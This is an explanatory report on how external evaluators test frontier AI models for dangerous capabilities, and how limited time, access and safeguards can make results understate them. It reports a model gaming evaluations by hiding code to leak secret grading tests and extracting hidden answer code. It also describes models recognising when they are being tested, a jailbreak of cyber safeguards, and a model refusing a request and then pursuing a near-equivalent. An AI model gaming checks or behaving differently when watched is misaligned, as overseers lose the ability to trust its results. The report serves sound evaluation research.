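# External evaluators' caveats about limited time and access, and their use as evidence that a dangerous AI capability was under-elicited

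## What do external evaluators do, and what does it mean to under-elicit a capability?

An external evaluator is a private or governmental organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence about them. Much of this work happens in the last days or weeks before a release. It concentrates on dangerous capabilities: whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out long projects without human supervision. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also test for these capabilities themselves, and the outside results serve as a second opinion when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

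The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Six of them matter most here:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models complete long software and research tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests made in partnership with developers from March 2023 to September 2026.
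- Apollo Research, a private organisation, tests for deception and scheming, including whether a model underperforms on purpose.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests biological knowledge and skills that could serve a weapon maker.
- Irregular, a private security firm, tests the ability to attack computer systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public body within the British government, tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyber, and for autonomy. Until February 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
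- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a public body within the Department of Commerce, succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers, that it had given the earlier institute early access to its o3 model for cyber and biological tests.

### One evaluation from agreement to publication

In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next flagship model, before its release. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio in turn asks for a version of the model close to the one users will get, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training.

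A well-prepared evaluator does much of its work before access begins. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute's staff design and approve the experiments and draft the report before they connect to the model. They cannot settle the final prompts, tool set-ups and model settings in advance, because these depend on how the particular model behaves. So a short testing window (the period before release when the evaluator can work with the model) probably limits the tuning of these settings most.

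SecureBio had from April 2 to April 9 to run its tests. OpenAI gave it two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development and may differ from the version finally released. OpenAI had turned off the filter that blocks hazardous biology requests before they reach the model, but the model still refused some of these requests because of its training.

A language model by itself only produces text, so an evaluator who wants to see it act also needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps track of earlier steps. (OpenAI calls this a "harness".) For one set of tasks, SecureBio used a standard scaffold from Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, and gave the model Python, a command line and specialist tools such as a simulator for a laboratory robot. A standard scaffold may not suit a new model. According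 to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the scaffold condenses earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view, and testing it without that feature understates what it can do.

SecureBio then tested two checkpoints. On a 322-question exam in practical virology, the later checkpoint scored 52.0%, higher than any human expert who had taken it. SecureBio also set practical tasks that combine biology with programming, and ran most of them at least ten times. Three staff scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two checkpoints.

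Tool errors and refusals made the scores harder to interpret. In the transcripts, SecureBio's staff found strong biological reasoning alongside simple errors in tool use, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. On one task, the model partly or wholly refused in 23% of attempts. SecureBio counted refusals as zero in one set of scores and left them out of another. In a separate series on protein design, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few remaining attempts.

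Failed attempts can also expose faults in the test. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in 2025, it reviewed many of an earlier checkpoint's failures and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged the difference too small to change its view of the risk, and noted that reviewing failed runs alone can only raise the estimate.

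After an evaluation, the evaluator shows its findings to the developer. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information to be removed from the public version, but says they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. The developer may summarise the findings in its system card, which reports a model's tests and risks at release. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.6 card a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment. SecureBio published a separate report on GPT-5.5 that gives the dates of access and explains how refusals were treated. NPR notes that system cards often include little detail of this kind.

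### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators try different prompts, allow repeated attempts or more computation, improve the scaffold, find ways past the safeguards, or train the model further on the kind of task being tested.

Evaluators make this effort because people who might misuse a model will make an effort too. In its guidelines for testing autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) said the target was what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement. A thief could retrain a stolen model, and a large public will try more prompts than any test team. METR also gave another reason, which is that a developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails the particular tests but keeps most of the underlying ability.

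Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, and the scaffold accepts a command only if the file name is in quotation marks. The model finds the bug and writes a correct fix, but leaves out the closing quotation mark. The scaffold returns an error, and the model keeps resending the same command until the budget runs out. It scores zero, even though the log contains the correct fix and one more line in the instructions would probably have let it succeed.

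METR's guidelines class simple formatting mistakes as "spurious" failures. Such failures recur in the same form, an attentive non-expert can spot them, and one easy fix works on nearly all tasks. Refusals on ethical grounds also count as spurious, because a little more training would probably remove them. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR places "tradeoffs" between the two, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it uses up its budget.

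The evaluator should correct the spurious failures, either by repairing the run or by counting it as a success. It should also try in good faith to overcome the real failures, using a separate set of practice tasks. Any real failures that remain in the final test count as failures. METR acknowledged that these categories were informed guesses it had not tested experimentally.

METR hoped that a small, experienced team with its equipment already in place could complete the procedure within a month, but warned that the result might still understate the model's capabilities. UK AISI tests models in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, but give low confidence that they have reached the model's most advanced capabilities. Testing with elicitation tailored to the model takes one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments take several weeks.

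A capability is under-elicited when testing measures it at a lower level than reasonable further effort would have shown. The word "reasonable" matters because almost any result would improve a little with another year of work, and that doesn't make a test defective. The missing quotation mark is a clear case of under-elicitation because the problem was plain in the log and fixing it took little effort.

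### Why a failure proves less than a success

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working attack that ran code on the server. This shows that the model can do such a thing. If it had found nothing, the model might have lacked the ability, or Irregular might have used the wrong prompt, the wrong scaffold or too small a budget.

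The point has a simple mathematical form. Let E be the set of all set-ups that a capable user could plausibly try, each a combination of prompt, scaffold, budget and further training, and let s(e) be the model's success rate under set-up e. The quantity of interest is the highest value of s(e) anywhere in E. An evaluator has time and access for only some of these set-ups, a smaller set T, and the best result in a part cannot exceed the best result in the whole:

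max s(e) over T ≤ max s(e) over E

A capability test normally gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because the evaluator tries only some of the possible set-ups. More time lets the evaluator try more of them, while more access allows set-ups that were out of reach before. An evaluator that cannot retrain the model can't test what it does after retraining, however many weeks the evaluation lasts.

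Chance can also hide a capability when evaluators make only a few attempts. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average under a given set-up will still fail ten independent attempts about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If all ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts could succeed even if the rate were far lower.

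A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the evaluator has excluded successes that aren't genuine, and these are becoming more common. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, the agent often exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. METR's estimate of the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement. Scores can also be too high when the answers were in the model's training data.

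A model's failure on a task is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability when the evaluator has ruled out more of the other explanations. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and found that it seemed to do worse than METR's. METR also allowed 32 million tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes) per attempt, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Checks like these don't establish the upper limit of a model's ability, but they make it less likely that the model is much more capable than its results show. As a more basic check, UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people designing new tests to run them on a leading model and read the logs by hand for tool faults that could lower the score.

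A lower bound is therefore different from an under-elicited result, and OpenAI's playbook distinguishes them by whether the shortfall was avoidable. If the scaffold or budget kept the model from showing something it could otherwise have done, OpenAI calls that "a measurement failure". If the evaluators pushed as far as was feasible and the score was still climbing, their report should present the score as a lower-bound estimate, which doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake.

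### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model an evaluator can reach.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. The results depend heavily on finding the right input, and no team can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Grey-box access is partial access to the model's internals. An evaluator might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, which is a more direct measure than asking the same question hundreds of times, or might train the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. White-box access is full access, which lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal states and choose how further training changes them.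 Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability that the model has. They also say it increases the risk that trade secrets or ways to defeat safeguards will leak.

A safeguards-off version of a model lacks the refusals and filters that would hide what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues class access to it as black-box, since the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs, but it can determine the result of an evaluation. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright a task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. A version without filters or trained refusals achieved the highest score that SecureBio had recorded on that task. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it could not have measured the model's ability on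 the task.

### From a test result to evidence

Evaluators often publish caveats saying that limits on time, access, information or scope affect what their results show. A regulator or court that wanted to use a caveat as evidence would have to address both its admissibility (whether a tribunal may consider it at all) and its weight (how much it should count once admitted). An evaluator's statement that a week was too short might be admissible and still carry little weight, depending on what someone wants to prove with it. The statement is fairly direct evidence about the evaluator's own test but only indirect evidence about the developer's, because the developer had the model for longer, could retrain it at will and knew which scaffold suited it.

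External testing depends partly on the developer, however. The developer decides how much time and access the evaluator gets, and the evaluator may have to take the developer's word for what it cannot check. METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested partly on OpenAI's assurance, which METR did not verify, that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. The question is what an evaluator's statement that it had too little time or access shows about the developer's own testing.

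## What have evaluators said about their time and access?

Evaluators and developers publish testing windows across scattered sources, including system cards, evaluators' reports and occasional footnotes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published windows for models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). miclchen used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and asks readers to check the original documents. The GPT-4.5 entry agrees with OpenAI's system card, and the GPT-5.5 entry with SecureBio's report. The other entries should count as provisional until someone checks them against the original documents.

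### Short testing windows

METR's early evaluations were quick. OpenAI gave it access to o1-preview on 3 September 2024, and METR stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the model's release. It had slightly longer with o1-mini, a smaller model it received on 28 August. In February 2025, METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. It also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, and wrote that it had done most of that work in one week.

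The windows then grew longer. METR says it spent three weeks on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, three weeks on GPT-5 that summer, and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. For GPT-5, METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. miclchen thinks this was the longest documented access to any recent model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first checkpoint. Findings must be ready before a release to inform the decision, so the useful part of a window can be shorter than the published figure.

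OpenAI and METR gave different figures for how long METR's work on o3 took. OpenAI wrote in its system card that the work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks". Both may be describing the same period, since 15 working days make three calendar weeks. They may also have counted different things, such as the days METR could use the model and the days it spent on the whole project. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR's figure is 40% longer. The word "only" suggests that METR considered even three weeks short.

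The government institutes have often had less time than METR. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on 29 September. Stein and colleagues write in a footnote to their research paper that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week for their evaluations. This fits those dates if the evaluators had to report before launch day. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

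Two months later, UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days. CAISI had one week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, CAISI again had a week, but UK AISI had three working days. That is enough time for automated tests but not for elicitation tailored to the model, according to UK AISI's timings for capability tests.

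### Earlier checkpoints and unfinished versions

Evaluators who test before release often test a different version of the model from the one users get. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its GPT-4.5 system card that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint, while OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the launched model. METR ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments", using a scaffold designed for o1, and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. Its results seemed consistent with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1.

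The account of METR's work in that system card ends with a broader warning that outside parties who test a model only after training can give only limited assurances about its safety. According to the card, stronger assurances may require tests during development, tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and an allowance for known gaps in elicitation. A longer window just before release would not by itself allow tests during development.

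The American and British institutes had more trouble with an unfinished version of o1 in December 2024. They reported that it had problems calling tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their staff ran preliminary tests on a set of development tasks and checked the results by hand for faults. They adjusted the prompts and environments, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

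Even after these repairs, the institutes said that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might score higher on many of the tests. They also expected ordinary users to find techniques that the testers had missed during their "limited period of access". The institutes spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, and said the results might therefore understate what o1 could achieve.

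The scores are hard to interpret for this reason. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, and the best earlier model solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 other challenges, and on those it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% while the best earlier model solved 90%. o1 may have been weaker on these easier tasks, but remaining tool faults could have produced the same result.

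Safeguards can also change late. In April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and, after six hours of expert red-teaming, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own red-teaming campaigns confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. Shakeel Hashim concluded in the article that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe.

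This caveat is about the safeguards and isn't evidence that UK AISI had under-elicited the model's capabilities. The institute had already found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

### Restricted access and limited scope

SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, only six of them weekdays, but the model's refusals were probably the greater limitation. The model refused so many questions from two of the three experts that SecureBio's scientists found it difficult to establish how much it knew in those experts' specialist fields. SecureBio also could not say how accurately the released product would refuse harmful requests, because for the tests OpenAI had switched off the content filter that users would encounter.

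Refusals were also hard to count. On the first of nine protein-design tasks, the model stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. Scoring every refusal as zero would have missed this. SecureBio's experts found that a harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened the refusals. However, SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, so it remained uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards.

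METR's latest evaluation in partnership with a developer was deliberately narrow. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September 2026, with ten business days of API access. That is half the time that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, calls appropriate for most evaluations (20 business days). METR used five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition and a test of conceptual reasoning. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

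METR called its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "preliminary". It said it had not tried to check whether Anthropic complied with any specific threshold in its policies, and had not assessed whether the model was aligned (whether its aims and behaviour were what its developer intended). According to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, METR found moderate gains over an earlier Anthropic model and thought it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI research.

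In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic determined that the model was far from replacing its researchers and added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". That fairly describes METR's findings as Diario TI reports them, but the sentence leaves out that the testing was preliminary and that METR had not set out to check a threshold. Anthropic printed METR's text, with those limits, elsewhere in the same card.

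OpenAI introduced its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on external alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and a section on UK AISI's test of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by watching the model. As of 20 November 2026, METR's list of evaluations included no report on GPT-6 Astra.

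UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was published on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved the network test. UK AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and it cautioned that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. Because the models succeeded, the length of the testing window matters less here than it would after a failure.

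### Gaps in the developer's evidence

When external evaluators review a developer's written case that a model is safe, their caveats are more about missing or weak evidence than about limited time. In March, five weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work or its overseers. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment tests were, and noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, which it took as a sign that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

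In May, METR reviewed a different argument from Anthropic, which had claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Although Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, METR (2026) originally wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR has since published an updated version of the review.

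METR objected to the strength of Anthropic's argument and did not need to show that anyone had missed a capability. An unsupported conclusion may still be true. METR's criticism differs from saying that a testing window was too short, but both leave the reader with less assurance than the developer's conclusion suggests.

### Published windows and caveats

The table gives the main published cases in order of release. A dash marks a detail missing from the source in the last column.

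| Model | Evaluator | Window | Access | Caveat or statement | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (Sept 2024) | METR | 3 to 9 September | o1-mini from 28 August | "until September 9th" | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | "Limited period" | Early version with tool faults | "a limited period of access to o1 before its public release" | Joint report by US AISI and UK AISI |
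| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint; some internal results | "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances" | System card by OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) | METR | Mostly one week | – | "Most of the work reported here was conducted in a single week." | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | "The work reported here was conducted over only three weeks." | METR's report and OpenAI's system card, quoted by miclchen |
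| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release | "took place over three weeks" | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Early snapshot (UK AISI) | "received less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5" | Stein and colleagues, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November | "took place over two weeks" | METR's report, quoted by miclchen |
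| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | – | "Testing began on 13th November and lasted 8 days." | Anthropic's system card, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | CAISI | One week | – | "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" | List by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – | List by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | CAISI | One week | – | "a one-week window" | List by miclchen |
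| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | "Apollo decided to not provide any formal assessment" | Anthropic's system card, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | Two checkpoints; content filter off | "the high refusal rate limited further analysis" | Report by SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | UK AISI | – | No proper test of final safeguards | Unable "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" | Article by Transformer |
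| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | – | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" | Summary by METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Sept 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API | "preliminary evaluation" | Summary by METR |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | – | Cyber safeguards off | "these results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged" | Abstract by AISI |

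These cases are not a representative sample. miclchen included only models with a published testing duration and notes that many others had external tests of undisclosed length. METR lists 12 evaluations or groups of evaluations done in partnership with developers, and the table gives a duration for seven of them. Most of the cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic. miclchen's only entry for Google is Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose external testers had black-box access in 2024 for "a number of weeks".

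It is also unclear whether the missing windows are longer or shorter than the known ones. An evaluator who felt rushed has a reason to publish the dates, which would make the known windows shorter than average. A developer that allowed very little time has a reason not to publish them, which would have the opposite effect. The table can show that some windows lasted a week or less, but not how common this is or whether windows across the industry are growing.

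The figures also differ in whether they cover the period when the evaluator had access or the period when it worked, and in whether they count calendar days or working days. An evaluator that receives a model seven days before launch has less than seven days to test it if the results are due before launch.

### Apollo gives no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release, but Anthropic's system card does not give its length.

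Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deceiving the people who oversee it. For example, OpenAI reported that Apollo told GPT-4.5 to pursue a particular goal at all costs, then placed it in situations where scheming would be the most effective way to succeed. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 and higher than GPT-4o, and Apollo concluded that it posed less scheming risk than o1.

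According to the Opus 4.6 system card, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of the model "at this stage" because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take "a significant amount of time".

The model's ability to recognise tests may partly explain why those experiments would have taken so long. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that internal and external analysis suggested the model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so. METR later raised the same concern about Anthropic's own alignment tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. An evaluator would then need more convincing scenarios, or a way to measure how much the model's awareness changes its behaviour. Either would probably take longer than running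 existing tests.

Apollo's decision shows that a specialist evaluator with some access to Opus 4.6 did not think it could reach a formal judgement in the time it had. It is therefore not evidence either that the model schemes or that it is safe. Apollo could have run its usual scenarios and published the scores with a caveat, but many readers would probably have remembered only the scores. By withholding its assessment, Apollo avoided the appearance of a clean result, though it did not delay the release.

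### METR has good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but no robust measurement

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had few of the access problems described above. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. OpenAI had to approve the published text.

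The difficulty arose because the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about METR's secret grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold.

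The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A simplified example shows why the choice has such a large effect. Suppose a test contains six very long tasks, and the agent solves two honestly, fails one and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the agent has succeeded on two of six tasks, below the 50% mark. If it counts as success, the agent has succeeded on five of six. If the evaluator leaves out the cheated tasks, the agent has succeeded on two of three, but the estimate is then based on only three tasks.

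METR ran into this last problem when it left out the cheating attempts, because it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time human work. The figure of more than 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as successes treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

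METR did not attribute this result to a lack of time. More time might still have helped, because METR believes that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It could have used the time to rewrite the instructions, close the loopholes and repeat the tests. Running the same tasks for longer would only have produced more attempts with the same problem.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk, but had to base it on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgement is reasonable, but less independent than METR's own measurement would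 have been, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model had cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI had detected incidents during internal use and shared them with METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems too. It added that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said outsiders could not rule this out through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

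Five months later, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. They based this on tests of publicly available models, so a short window before release cannot fully explain the difficulty.

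## How much capability can a short or restricted test miss?

Researchers can measure how much capability a limit hides by testing the same model with and without it. The amount varies widely. On some tests, far more effort adds less than one percentage point, while on others, a model that can answer most of the questions scores little better than chance under the restriction. The cause of the loss also matters, because extra days will not help an evaluator who lacks permission to retrain the model or switch off its refusals.

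### Unrepaired faults and unsuitable scaffolds

When METR corrected for seven faulty tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose by about 28%. This is one of the few measurements of how much faults in a test can lower a model's measured capability. The same correction raised the horizon of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, by about as much, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Such faults therefore matter more when an evaluator asks whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold than when it asks whether a new model is a large step beyond the last one.

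The choice of scaffold had a larger effect. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on METR's own scaffold, but estimated less than one hour on OpenAI's Codex scaffold. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, an evaluator who had only the Codex scaffold would probably have reported less than half the horizon METR measured.

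METR suspected that OpenAI had built Codex for somewhat different work. A simple scaffold that condensed the model's earlier steps also seemed to do worse than METR's main scaffold, on which METR had spent far more effort, mostly before the testing window opened. A short window therefore probably hinders an evaluator with a mature scaffold less than it hinders a newcomer, who has to build one during the window.

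Evaluators lose some time for reasons outside their control. On 12 November 2025, eight days after METR got access, it learned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Nobody knows how much higher the score would have been if METR had spent the first eight days testing a version without the possible bug.

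### Small computing budgets

The best measurements concern computing budgets. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each attempt, and they count an attempt that reaches the cap as a failure even if the model was making progress.

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that the institute and Irregular ran on models released before and during November 2025. Each organisation used a selection of its own private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of its tasks only when given more than 10 million. The newer models gained more from larger budgets than the older ones did.

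Success rates rose by about the same amount each time UK AISI doubled the token budget. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the budget, so each one adds a little over five percentage points. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

A tight token cap effectively removes the longest tasks from a test but barely affects the short ones. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. No model completed the simulated 20-hour attack on a corporate network with a budget below 30 million tokens.

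The token budget has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which UK AISI estimates as the length of hacking task the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model. The larger budget also made the trend in the past year's leading models about 60% steeper, so testing with a low cap can underestimate the pace of progress as well as current capability.

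The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it is probably longer than any task the models attempted. UK AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in its suite of narrow hacking tasks takes 12 hours. But a separate study by Lyptus Research also found a longer horizon with a larger token budget. The Decoder reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million.

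Even a very large token budget may be too small for some tasks. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to improve further with more.

Results in other subjects are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks in each. They raised the token budget, condensed earlier steps when the record grew too long, and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without.

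| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
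| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI reports a much bigger gain from a lower starting point: raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

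The gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks because the sample had only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than eight percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points without that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also gave full credit if any submitted answer was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

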